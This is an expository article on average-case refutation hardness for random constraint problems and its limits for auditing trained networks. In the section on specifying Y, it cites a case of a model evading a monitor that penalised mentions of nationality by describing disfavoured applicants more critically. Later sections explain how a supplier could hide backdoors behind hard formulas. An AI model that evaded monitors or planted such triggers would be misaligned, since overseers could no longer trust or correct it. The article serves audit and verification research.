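# Average-case refutation hardness and the auditing of trained models

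## What it takes to certify that something is absent

Average-case refutation hardness is a topic in computational complexity, the study of how much time problems take to solve. To refute a set of constraints is to prove that nothing satisfies all of them at once. "Average-case" means that the constraints are drawn at random rather than chosen to be as difficult as possible. For random constraints, there is a wide range in which almost every set has no solution, but nobody knows a fast way to prove this for a given set. The topic bears on the auditing of trained neural networks because some audits aim to establish a claim of the same form, that no input makes the network produce a certain kind of output.

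### Formulas and random constraints

A Boolean variable is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause joins literals with "or", and a formula joins clauses with "and". An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if every clause contains at least one true literal. A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment satisfies it. k-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula with k literals in each clause is satisfiable.

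The clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$" is false only when $x_1$ is false, $x_2$ is true and $x_3$ is false, which is one of the eight settings of its three variables. A clause of three literals therefore rules out exactly one eighth of all assignments. Eight clauses on the same three variables, one for each pattern of negations, rule out every assignment, but removing any one of these clauses leaves one setting of the three variables allowed. With a hundred variables and several hundred clauses, the sets of assignments they rule out overlap in complicated ways, which makes it hard to tell whether any assignment is left.

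k-SAT is one example of a constraint satisfaction problem, or CSP: n variables, and m constraints that each limit the joint values of a few of them. The other example that matters here is k-XOR, where each constraint fixes the parity of k variables, that is, whether an odd or an even number of them are true. If one writes true as −1 and false as +1, parity becomes multiplication, and a 3-XOR constraint is an equation such as $x_1 x_2 x_3 = -1$. An assignment picked by coin flips satisfies a 3-SAT clause with probability 7/8 and a k-XOR constraint with probability 1/2.

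A random k-SAT formula consists of m clauses drawn independently and uniformly from all possible clauses of k literals over n variables. Whether it is satisfiable depends largely on the density, m/n. For k = 3, any fixed assignment satisfies all m clauses with probability $(7/8)^m$, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is $2^n (7/8)^m$. Above a density of about 5.19, this number shrinks to zero as n grows, so almost every formula is unsatisfiable.

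The true changeover comes at a somewhat lower density, called the satisfiability threshold. Below it a random formula almost surely has a solution, and above it a random formula almost surely has none. Ding, Sly and Sun (2014), in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*, proved that this threshold exists when k is large enough. In 2026 Carenini and, shortly afterwards, an OpenAI model proved it for every k from 3 upward. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, gives a readable version of the second proof. The 2026 proofs establish that the threshold exists but don't determine its value. The usual figure for 3-SAT, about 4.27 clauses per variable, comes from statistical physics calculations that haven't been fully proved.

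### Finding a solution and ruling one out

One satisfying assignment is enough to prove that a formula is satisfiable, and anyone can check it by substituting the values. Proving that a formula with $n$ variables is unsatisfiable requires excluding all $2^n$ assignments, which no single assignment can do. Trying them one by one works in principle, but with 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ assignments, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

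A refutation algorithm is a method of excluding them all that does better than this, at least on most formulas. The definition has three parts, which Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer (2015), in *How to refute a random CSP*, state for random CSPs of every kind. For satisfiability they come to this:

- On every formula, the algorithm outputs either "unsatisfiable" or "don't know".
- It never outputs "unsatisfiable" on a formula that has a solution.
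- On random formulas of the stated density, the probability of "don't know" goes to zero as n grows.

The ban on errors covers every formula, however unlikely, and randomness enters only in the last condition. Kothari and Tudose (2025) point out in *Refuting constraint satisfaction problems* that the demand for frequent success excludes an algorithm that always outputs "don't know", which never errs. The ban on errors excludes an algorithm that always outputs "unsatisfiable". Yu (2026) calls this cheating in *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs*, because a random formula of high density still has a tiny chance of being satisfiable.

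For a random 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 1,000 clauses, the expected number of solutions is $2^{100}(7/8)^{1000}$, or roughly $10^{-28}$. A person who declared every such formula unsatisfiable without reading it would almost certainly never be wrong. This isn't refutation, though, because the confidence comes entirely from knowing how the formula was generated, and it disappears if somebody may have slipped in a formula with a hidden solution. A certificate has to hold up even then, because it is evidence about the formula itself, not the process that usually produces such formulas. This is why an auditor who doesn't fully trust the source of a model would want a certificate.

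Refutations also differ in how much they establish. A weak refutation shows only that no assignment satisfies every constraint, so it leaves open that some assignment satisfies all but one. A strong refutation shows that every assignment leaves at least some fixed fraction δ of the constraints unsatisfied. (Usage varies: Allen and colleagues speak of δ-refutation in general and keep "strong" for the largest δ that is possible, close to 1/8 for 3-SAT and 1/2 for k-XOR. The looser sense, any fixed δ, is more convenient here.)

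Weak refutation is easy for k-XOR because the constraints are linear equations over two values, and the elimination method from school algebra finds any contradiction among them. It seems to be much harder to show that every assignment violates, say, a tenth of the equations, and elimination doesn't help with that.

A strong refutation of a 3-SAT formula certifies that every assignment violates at least a constant fraction of the clauses, so it can exist only where that is true. This holds for random formulas at high density. With 140 clauses per variable, a standard bound on sums of random variables shows that almost surely no assignment satisfies more than 92.5% of the clauses. Gamarnik notes that nobody has ruled out a range of densities just above the satisfiability threshold where formulas are unsatisfiable but some assignment violates only a vanishing fraction of the clauses. In such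 a range, at most weak refutation would be possible.

Search and refutation can also go together. The goal in *Certifiable Near-Optimality*, a paper from September 2026, is to find algorithms that output both an assignment and a certificate that no other assignment satisfies more than a small extra fraction ε of the constraints.

### Hard in the worst case, hard on average

A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast algorithm fails on some inputs. It is hard on average, for a given way of drawing inputs, if every fast algorithm fails on a substantial share of the inputs drawn that way. An algorithm is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Worst-case hardness doesn't imply average-case hardness, since the difficult inputs may be rare and contrived.

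3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Until recently, many researchers believed the exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP and states that 3-SAT on n variables needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both proved the hypothesis false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponential part of the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, which eventually falls below $2^{cn}$ for every c above zero. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler disproof.

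The new algorithm decides every formula correctly, so it also serves as a refutation algorithm for random formulas at any density, and we can no longer claim that refuting them takes fully exponential time. Whether it can be done in polynomial time remains open. Feige's hypothesis is that no polynomial-time algorithm refutes most random 3-SAT formulas at every large constant density.

The claimed refutation changes nothing in practice. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, traced the constants through the proof and found that, for formulas of bounded density, the algorithm is guaranteed to beat trying every assignment only when the total number of variables and clauses takes more than a billion binary digits to write down. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, reached the same conclusion by a different argument, showing that the algorithm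 is exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

Random formulas are often easier than the worst ones. Kothari and Tudose compare the two for 3-SAT. For arbitrary formulas, the polynomial-time method they cite for bounding the satisfiable fraction needs on the order of $n^3$ clauses, a constant fraction of all possible clauses. For random formulas, about $n^{3/2}$ clauses are enough. This number is called the spectral threshold, and it is still far above the roughly $4.27n$ clauses at which solutions disappear. With a million variables, the comparison is a billion clauses to about four million, ignoring constant factors as the theory mostly does.

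### Existence, checking and finding

Discussions of whether something can be certified often conflate three questions: whether a short certificate exists, whether someone can check it quickly, and whether someone can find it quickly.

A satisfying assignment certifies that a formula is satisfiable. It is n bits long and can be checked in one pass through the clauses, but finding it is hard. Every unsatisfiable formula can be certified by a table that lists, for each of the $2^n$ assignments, a clause that it violates. Each line is trivial to check, but there are $2^n$ of them, so the table is neither short nor quick to check as a whole. Whether every unsatisfiable formula has a proof whose length and checking time are polynomial in the formula's size is an open problem, known as NP versus coNP, and most complexity theorists expect the answer to be no.

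For random formulas, whether short refutations exist and whether an algorithm can find them efficiently remain separate questions. Tzameret (2013), in *Sparser Random 3-SAT Refutation Algorithms and the Interpolation Problem*, describes a polynomial-time refutation algorithm at low enough density as an average-case version of "P = coNP", and short certificates that can be checked but not necessarily found as an average-case version of "NP = coNP". A survey table in *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) makes the same distinction between "efficient" refutations, which a polynomial-time algorithm produces, and "existential" ones, which are only required to exist.

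A fast refutation algorithm answers all three questions at once. Since it never errs, a record of its run is a certificate that anyone can check by repeating the run. The existence of short certificates doesn't obviously imply a fast refutation algorithm, and this might matter a good deal for audits, because the party that finds a certificate need not be the party that checks it. A developer with a large budget and full knowledge of how the model was made could search for a certificate, and a regulator with a laptop could check it. This arrangement requires that short certificates exist and that someone, not necessarily the regulator, has a way of finding them.

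### Why clean tests are not a certificate

The usual way to look for bad behavior in a network is to try inputs. Suppose the network fails on a fraction p of the inputs from some distribution, and an auditor independently draws N inputs from that distribution. The network passes all N tests with probability $(1-p)^N$. If it passes them all, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which this probability is 5%. Solving $(1-p)^N = 0.05$ gives p ≈ (ln 20)/N, or about 3/N.

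A million clean tests still allow a failure rate of up to three per million inputs, which would mean 300 failures a day for a service that handles a hundred million requests daily. The auditor needs three billion clean tests to lower the bound to one in a billion. These guarantees are enough for many products, but they depend on the tests being drawn at random from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive in use.

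The 3/N bound does not cover inputs that somebody chooses. Suppose a network misbehaves only when a particular pattern of 40 bits appears at a fixed place in the input. About one in a trillion uniformly random inputs contains that pattern, so a million random tests will miss it with a probability of 99.9999%. A person who knows the pattern can trigger the failure every time. Skilled testers who hunt for failures are well worth having, because they will often do much better than random sampling. But if they find nothing, the bound does not apply, since their inputs were not random draws, and the auditor has to rely on a judgment about how good the testers were.

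A formula with 100 variables may have exactly one satisfying assignment. A million random assignments have less than one chance in $10^{24}$ of including it, so the test results will almost certainly look the same as those for an unsatisfiable formula. An algorithm that output "unsatisfiable" based on such tests would break the rule against errors on the very formulas the rule is meant to cover.

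### The general form of the audit claim

Write f for the function that a trained network computes, X for a set of inputs and Y for a set of outputs that ought never to occur. The claim that an audit would like to certify is then

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad f(x) \notin Y.$$

In image recognition, X might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph of a stop sign by at most a small amount per pixel, and Y every label other than "stop sign". For a language model, X might be all prompts up to some length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that such a model reads), there are $10^{100}$ prompts of just 20 tokens. Y is harder to define for a language model, because a claim about every input needs a definition of Y that a program can apply, and "instructions for making a weapon" has no precise boundary.

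A single input in X whose output lies in Y disproves the claim, but proving it requires ruling out every input in X. Unsatisfiability is a special case in which X is the set of all $2^n$ assignments, f(x) is the number of clauses that x violates, and Y contains only zero. The two claims therefore have the same logical form, but this doesn't imply that certifying an actual network is as hard as refuting a random formula. Some claims of this form are very easy to prove, for instance when the network's last layer can't produce a value in Y whatever it receives.

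The definition of a refutation algorithm carries over nearly word for word. A certifying audit tool would output "the claim holds" or "don't know", and it would never output "the claim holds" for a network that has a bad input in X. The requirement that the algorithm succeed on most instances is harder to carry over. "Most" has an exact meaning for random formulas because the problem specifies their distribution, but nobody has written down the distribution that trained networks come from.

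## Turning an audit question into a refutation problem

Before asking for a certificate, an auditor has to specify the network f, then the set X of inputs, then the set Y of unwanted outputs. Each step can introduce problems, but for language models the worst come from specifying Y, because nobody yet knows how to write "deceptive" or "harmful" as a condition on outputs.

### Fixing the network, the inputs and the condition

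The network has to be one particular function. A proof about one set of weights doesn't cover the next fine-tuned version, and a proof that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't automatically cover the rounded arithmetic of a chip. People also rarely deploy a network by itself. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, reads web pages and tool results, and may run in a loop, so the auditor must either include all this in f or accept that the proof doesn't cover it.

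X can be too narrow or too wide. Network verifiers typically work with sets described by linear inequalities, such as a box in which each pixel may differ slightly from its value in a given photograph. The set of all photographs of stop signs has no such description. An auditor can instead certify small boxes around chosen photographs, but this leaves out every photograph outside those boxes. If X contains every possible image, it includes noise that nobody will ever submit. Some of that noise probably produces a bad output, which would make the claim false and impossible to certify.

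Y is easy to write down for some networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early network verifier, studied aircraft collision avoidance networks that score each possible maneuver and recommend the one with the lowest score. For these networks, "the recommendation changes" is a comparison between a few scores.

Deception, by contrast, depends on more than the output. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a definition from Ward and colleagues: S deceives T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision or action, T believes the proposition and it is false, and S does not believe it. The sentence "the shop is closed today" can be true, an honest mistake or a deception, depending on the shop, the speaker and the listener. For algorithms, the paper replaces "believes" with "acts as though", but determining whether a network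 acts as though the shop were open requires examining its behavior on many inputs, and the listener is still outside the network. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) sets intention aside and considers whether a system's signals lead a receiver to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system. Y would then have to include a formula for the receiver.

A condition on a network's internal activations is no harder to state formally than a condition on its outputs, but researchers can't yet read the network's beliefs from those activations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why. Labeling behavior as strategic deception requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, and for current models the facts may not settle those claims. In one of the paper's examples, a model summarizes loan applications for a second copy of itself.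 Training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality, and the model came to describe disfavored applicants in more critical language. It might have been planning to fool the monitor, or it might have acquired a reflex, and the summaries would look the same. Without examples they can label confidently, researchers can't test a proposed detector, let alone use one to define Y.

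A second network that scores texts for harm could replace the definition. The claim "no prompt makes f produce a text that scores above 0.9" is well formed, but proving it would only establish a limit on the scores. The model f could still produce harmful texts that the scorer underrates, and a single harmless text that the scorer overrates would make the claim false.

Even an exact condition can be the wrong one to test. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) discusses non-interference, which requires that a secret part of the input have no effect on the output. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, a trained network will fail this test, typically by a margin too small to matter. People want the secret to have no appreciable effect, a property that is one level higher in Wurm's classification of difficulty.

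### One unit per clause

When f, X and Y are all exact, an audit question can be literally a refutation problem. A ReLU unit, a common building block of neural networks, adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z). Let every input be 0 or 1, where 1 means true. A literal then has the value $x_i$, or $1 - x_i$ if it is negated, and each clause C gets one unit:

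$$h_C(x) = \max(0,\ 1 - \text{number of true literals in } C).$$

The unit outputs 1 if no literal in the clause is true. If at least one is true, the second expression is zero or negative and the unit outputs 0. The network's output f(x) is the sum of the units' outputs, which is the number of clauses x violates. So the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the output is never 0.

Four clauses of three literals can rule out at most half of all assignments, so a small unsatisfiable example needs shorter clauses. Take "$x_1$ or $x_2$", "$x_1$ or not $x_2$", "not $x_1$ or $x_2$" and "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$". The network is

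$$f(x) = \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_2 - x_1) + \max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

with the units in the same order as the clauses.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 in every row, so the table proves the claim, but such a table doubles in length with each added variable. Without the fourth clause, the output on input (1, 1) would be 0.

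The inputs must be restricted to 0 and 1, because at $x_1 = x_2 = 1/2$ all four units output 0 even though the formula has no solution. With three literals per clause, every unit outputs 0 at the midpoint, since three half-true literals add up to 1.5. A verifier that takes X to be the whole box would report the midpoint as a counterexample, which doesn't show whether the formula has a solution. Linear inequalities can't exclude the midpoint without also excluding some of the 0/1 points, because any set they describe that contains two points also contains everything between them.

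Katz and colleagues added units meant to keep each input near 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that every input between 0 and 1 passes that check. Their replacement uses two ReLU units to compute $|x - 1/2| - 1/2$, which is zero only at 0 and 1, and requires the result to be zero. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, avoids side conditions by using four units for each clause. That network's maximum output over the whole input box is exactly one third of the largest number of clauses that a single assignment can satisfy, because rounding an input to 0s and 1s never lowers the output.

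The one-unit encoding turns a random 3-SAT formula into a random sparse network with a hidden layer of m units, each reading three of the n inputs with weights of +1 or −1. A certificate that the output never reaches 0 is a refutation of the formula, and a certificate that it never falls below δm is a strong refutation. Since the translation is quick, a verifier that never wrongly certifies a network and settles most of these networks in polynomial time would also refute random formulas in polynomial time. If Feige's hypothesis is true, no verifier can do this at every large constant density. This theorem assumes an unproven conjecture and applies only to networks built from random formulas, not to trained networks.

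### The worst case

If the network can be anything, we need only assume P ≠ NP to show that auditing it is hard. Deciding whether a bad input exists is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 by translating 3-SAT into networks. Certifying that none exists is therefore coNP-complete, so it is as hard as proving arbitrary formulas unsatisfiable.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of that proof, which places the problem in NP. This requires short evidence that a bad input exists. The input itself may not be short enough, because nobody had shown that it can be written with a modest number of digits. They instead used the list of active units, those with positive z. Fixing this list makes the network linear, so linear programming can find a bad input with that list or rule one out in polynomial time. All the difficulty lies in the $2^r$ possible lists for r units. They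 also showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output.

Even approximate answers can be hard to compute. One common measure of robustness is the smallest total change to an input that alters the network's answer. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this to within a factor of about ln n for n neurons, unless P = NP. For a network's largest output over a region defined by linear inequalities, *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves NP-hardness, and no approximation factor is achievable. An approximation within any factor would reveal whether the maximum is positive, which is already hard to decide.

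Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, analyze the obvious exact method, which lists every region of the input space on which the network is linear. With d inputs and ℓ layers of at most n units, it takes $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ steps, up to a polynomial factor. This is polynomial when d and ℓ are fixed, but infeasible for images, where d is large. Their proof that the method is essentially optimal assumes the exponential time hypothesis, but the NP-hardness results don't depend on it.

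Other audit questions have a different logical form, and Wurm classifies several of them. Non-interference and monotonicity (for example, a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises) are coNP-complete, like ordinary verification. Backdoors are harder, because the question is whether there is a trigger such that every input carrying it gets the attacker's chosen label. Combining "there is" with "for every" puts this question one level above NP, and Wurm proves it complete for that level when the trigger's values come from a finite list. No method can answer it in general with polynomially many robustness checks unless the polynomial hierarchy (the series of complexity classes defined by alternating "there is" and "for every") collapses, which most complexity theorists don't expect.

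Wurm also shows why the first step, fixing the network, matters. Hardware faults or imprecise chips can leave each weight uncertain within a small interval. Deciding whether some combination of weights and input gives a bad output is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution, because unknown weights multiply unknown values. This holds even for networks without ReLUs, for which the same question takes polynomial time when the weights are fixed.

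### Adding noise to the weights

Wurm cites Soltanalian's theorem, which rules out a general guarantee that a little random noise will make verification fast. Noise might seem likely to destroy the hard cases, because networks built from formulas have weights set to exactly the right values, while trained networks are less neat. Noise does help in a similar way with the simplex method for linear programming, which is slow on contrived inputs but fast on average once noise is added to them.

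In Soltanalian's model, an adversary picks the network, and every weight and constant then receives independent Gaussian noise. The verifier must always answer correctly. If the verifier's average running time were polynomial in the size of the network, the number of digits and the inverse of the noise level, then randomized algorithms could solve every NP problem in polynomial time. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer, weights between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048.

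The proof relies on Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. In the four-unit encoding, the network's maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. A threshold halfway between leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.0167m, on either side. The noise shifts the output, but Soltanalian's upper bound on the shift averages less than 0.015m. The margin and the shift both grow in proportion to m, and the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$. The large margin is essential because if the two cases differed by a single clause, the margin would stay constant and the total noise would eventually exceed it as m grew.

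The argument extends to random formulas. In almost every random 3-SAT formula with more than roughly 230 clauses per variable, each assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. Whoever adds the noise can check that it stays within the margin, so a proof that the noisy network is safe would still refute the original formula. Under Feige's hypothesis, noise of this size doesn't make these random networks easy to prove safe either.

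### Certifying from labeled examples

An auditor who can only submit inputs and see a model's answers has less information than a verifier who can read its weights. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) ask how many labeled examples such an auditor needs. They define a certificate as a set of inputs with their correct outputs that only one function in a given class fits. The certificate is valid only if the model belongs to that class.

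Their sharpest theorem, from May 2026, concerns threshold circuits, whose gates output 1 when a weighted sum reaches a set value. If such a circuit computes a function of n bits with s gates and a depth of at least 2, and the candidates include circuits of the same depth with s + 1 gates, then the certificate must contain all $2^n$ inputs. This is because the extra gate can detect one particular input and change the output there. There are therefore $2^n$ incorrect candidates, each wrong on a different input, and each example rules out only one of them. For some functions, polynomially many examples are enough when the candidates are limited to s gates.

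The same construction works in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with one more attention head in the last layer and six more coordinates in the vectors passed between layers. Allowing polynomially many mistakes doesn't help, because the certificate must still be exponentially large. The number of examples becomes manageable if we allow a fixed fraction ε of mistakes, but the model may then be wrong on $\varepsilon 2^n$ inputs.

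These impostors are artificial, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also trained real ones. They trained 150 transformers at each of three lengths (8, 10 and 12 bits) to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct. They kept the models that passed extensive checks without error, then tested them on pairs of numbers held out from training. One model still made mistakes at 8 bits, ten did at 10 bits, and 44 did at 12 bits. The faulty models mostly failed on different sums. At 10 bits, no two of the ten shared an error, and at 12 bits, 40 of the 44 had errors that didn't overlap.

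Ten well-chosen examples would expose all ten faulty models at 10 bits. An auditor who doesn't know where the errors are and samples at random needs 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of catching all ten. Limiting the search to likely places (correct sums and sums with one wrong bit among the three highest) cut the test set by two thirds at 10 bits and kept 90% of the error locations. At 12 bits, however, one faulty model had no errors in the restricted set.

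The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce rare, scattered errors on a small task, though most of the 450 models made no errors on the held-out pairs. It doesn't show that training produces anything like the full range of impostors in the theorem. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the biases of training make certification easier than their bounds suggest.

### Why the worst case predicts little

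Verification would still be NP-hard even if every network ever trained were easy to certify. The number of units is a poor measure of difficulty, because a unit whose z keeps the same sign throughout X needs no case split. A network of 300 units, the size that Katz and colleagues verified with far fewer case splits than the worst case allows, has about $10^{90}$ conceivable lists of active units. If only 20 of the units can switch within X, about a million lists remain. According to Soltanalian, fast algorithms may still exist under conditions such as a bounded number of units that can switch, or margins that result from training.

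The hardness can also depend on requiring an exact answer. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer and 0/1 inputs always outputs 0. The paper also gives a randomized test that reads a number of weights independent of the network's size. The test usually accepts networks that always output 0, and usually rejects those that would need changes to a sizable fraction of their weights before they output 0 on nearly all inputs. It doesn't help detect backdoors, because a network whose backdoor is triggered by one input in a trillion already outputs 0 on nearly all inputs.

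The worst case matters if the network's supplier is the adversary, because the supplier chooses the instance. It could add a block of units that encodes a difficult formula and triggers the bad output only when the input satisfies that formula. Certifying the network would then require refuting the formula. With an honest supplier, the difficulty depends on which networks training tends to produce, and we can't infer that from NP-completeness. Random formulas have a known distribution, and typical instances seem hard to refute, but trained networks may not resemble them.

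## Refutation by case analysis and the length of resolution proofs

The difficulty of refuting random formulas is largely conjectural, but it has been proved for methods that work by case analysis. These methods assume that a variable is true, follow the consequences, and then assume that it is false. The best SAT solvers (programs that decide satisfiability) and most network verifiers work this way.

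### The resolution rule

Resolution is a proof system with a single rule, which derives the clause "A or B" from the clauses "A or x" and "B or not x", where A and B stand for any further literals. The rule is sound because if x is false, A must contain a true literal, and if x is true, B must. A refutation is a list of clauses that ends in the empty clause, which has no literals and so can't be true. Each clause either belongs to the formula or follows from two earlier clauses by the rule. The length of a refutation is the number of clauses in it.

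The unsatisfiable four-clause formula from the network example has a refutation of length seven:

| Line | Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$ or $x_2$ | formula |
| 2 | $x_1$ or not $x_2$ | formula |
| 3 | not $x_1$ or $x_2$ | formula |
| 4 | not $x_1$ or not $x_2$ | formula |
| 5 | $x_1$ | lines 1 and 2, on $x_2$ |
| 6 | not $x_1$ | lines 3 and 4, on $x_2$ |
| 7 | empty clause | lines 5 and 6, on $x_1$ |

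Every unsatisfiable formula has a resolution refutation, so what matters is how long the shortest one is.

### A solver's run is a proof

Given these four clauses, a backtracking solver might start by setting $x_1$ to false. If it then sets $x_2$ to false, it violates clause 1, and if it sets $x_2$ to true, it violates clause 2. It goes back, sets $x_1$ to true, violates clauses 3 and 4 in the same way, and reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. The two dead ends under "$x_1$ false" correspond to line 5 of the refutation, which resolves clauses 1 and 2. The other two correspond to line 6.

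This translation works for any run that ends in "unsatisfiable". We label each dead end of the search tree with a clause that the solver's choices so far violate. Where the tree branches on x, we resolve the two branches' labels on x, or keep one of them if it doesn't contain x. Either way, the choices made before the branching violate the new label. At the root the solver has made no choices, so the label must be the empty clause. The run therefore yields a refutation with no more clauses than the search tree has nodes. So if every refutation is long, every run is long, however the solver picks its variables.

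Plain backtracking produces tree-like refutations, which must derive a clause again each time they reuse it. Modern solvers avoid much of this repetition by clause learning. At a dead end, the solver works out which choices caused the conflict and adds a clause that forbids that combination. Buss and Nordström (2019), in *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, explain that each learned clause has a short resolution derivation, so the run still gives a resolution proof, sometimes one exponentially shorter than a tree-like proof. Conversely, a clause-learning solver that restarts often, never deletes a learned clause and always branches on the right variable needs only time polynomial in the length of the shortest resolution proof. Real solvers have to guess which variable to branch on, and unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm always finds a resolution proof close to the shortest.

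A lower bound on the length of resolution proofs shows that resolution-based solvers are slow and that no short resolution proof exists, so even a developer with an unlimited budget couldn't find one for a regulator to check. The bound doesn't cover solvers that add steps from outside resolution, such as Gaussian elimination on parity constraints.

### Why random formulas need long proofs

In 1988, Chvátal and Szemerédi proved that random k-SAT formulas with k ≥ 3 need exponentially long resolution refutations at every constant density above the satisfiability threshold. For each such density there is a constant κ > 0 such that almost no formula in n variables has a refutation with fewer than $2^{\kappa n}$ clauses. The theorem doesn't assume P ≠ NP or any other conjecture. Ben-Sasson and Wigderson later found a simpler proof based on the width of clauses, meaning the number of literals they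 contain.

Random clauses spread out over the variables. A set of s clauses has 3s places for variables, and a small random set rarely fills many of them with repeats. The expected number of sets of s clauses that involve at most 1.6s variables is no more than $(C\Delta(s/n)^{0.4})^s$ for some constant C. At constant density this is negligible until s reaches a certain fraction of n. So there is a number $s_0$, proportional to n, such that almost surely every set of s clauses with $s \le s_0$ involves more than 1.6s variables. This property is a form of expansion, and it has two consequences:

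- Every set of up to $s_0$ clauses is satisfiable, because there are enough variables to give each clause one of its own and set it so that the clause is true.
- In every such set, many variables occur only once. If s clauses fill their 3s places with more than 1.6s different variables, at least 0.2s of these variables occur in a single place.

Expansion forces every refutation to contain a wide clause. Define the count of a clause D in a refutation as the smallest number of the formula's own clauses that together imply D. Each of the formula's own clauses has a count of 1. The empty clause has a count above $s_0$, because any $s_0$ of the formula's clauses are jointly satisfiable and so can't imply a contradiction. A derived clause's count is at most the sum of the counts of the two clauses it is derived from, so the first clause with a count above $s_0/2$ has a count of at most $s_0$.

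Let D be this clause, and take a smallest set of the formula's clauses that implies it. Suppose that a variable y occurs in only one clause E of this set. Without E the set doesn't imply D, so some assignment satisfies all the other clauses and violates D. If y did not appear in D, we could set y to make E true without affecting whether the other clauses or D are true. The whole set would then be true and D false, which is impossible because the set implies D. So D contains every variable that occurs in only one clause of the set, and there are at least $s_0/10$ of those.

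The last step is Ben-Sasson and Wigderson's width–size relation. Let w be the smallest number such that some refutation of the formula contains no clause wider than w. For a k-SAT formula on n variables,

$$\text{length} \;\ge\; \exp\!\left(\Omega\!\left(\frac{(w-k)^2}{n}\right)\right), \qquad \text{tree-like length} \;\ge\; 2^{\,w-k},$$

where Ω stands for "at least a constant times". When w is a fixed fraction of n, both bounds are exponential in n, which gives Chvátal and Szemerédi's theorem.

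*Bounded-Depth Frege Lower Bounds for Random 3-CNFs via Deterministic Restrictions* (Gryaznov and Talebanfard, 2024) outlines why the first bound holds. Take a refutation with L clauses, and call a clause wide if it has more than w/2 literals. There are 2n literals, so one of them occurs in at least a fraction w/4n of the wide clauses, and setting it to true removes those clauses. After about (4n/w) ln L such steps no wide clause is left, so the remaining formula has a refutation of width w/2. But each step lowers the required width by at most one. (If one value of a variable would lower it by more, the other value doesn't lower it at all, and the argument sets the variable to that other value in advance.) So there are at least w/2 steps, and L is at least about $e^{w^2/8n}$.

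With a million variables, a required width of 10,000 yields only about 270,000 clauses, while a width of 100,000 yields more than $10^{540}$. The relation gives no useful bound when the width w is below about $\sqrt{n \log n}$. Buss and Nordström describe a family of formulas about orderings that has refutations of linear length, although the required width grows like the cube root of the formula's size.

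### How the length depends on density

Additional clauses give a solver more ways to reach a contradiction. In *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF Formulas*, Beame, Karp and colleagues showed that running times decline gradually as the density Δ rises, with an exponent that shrinks in inverse proportion to a fixed power of Δ. Hard formulas therefore also occur away from the satisfiability threshold, although earlier experiments, in which running times peaked sharply at the threshold and fell quickly above it, might suggest otherwise.

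Beame and colleagues' upper bound for 3-SAT comes from a simple procedure that tries every assignment to a set of variables whose size is a constant times n/Δ. Each assignment makes one literal false in many clauses, leaving so many two-literal clauses that they almost surely contradict each other. 2-SAT can be solved in polynomial time, so each case can be too. The total time is $2^{O(n/\Delta)}$ up to a polynomial factor, which becomes polynomial at about $n^2/\log n$ clauses. They also proved that a backtracking solver that picks variables in a fixed order achieves this bound and can't do better.

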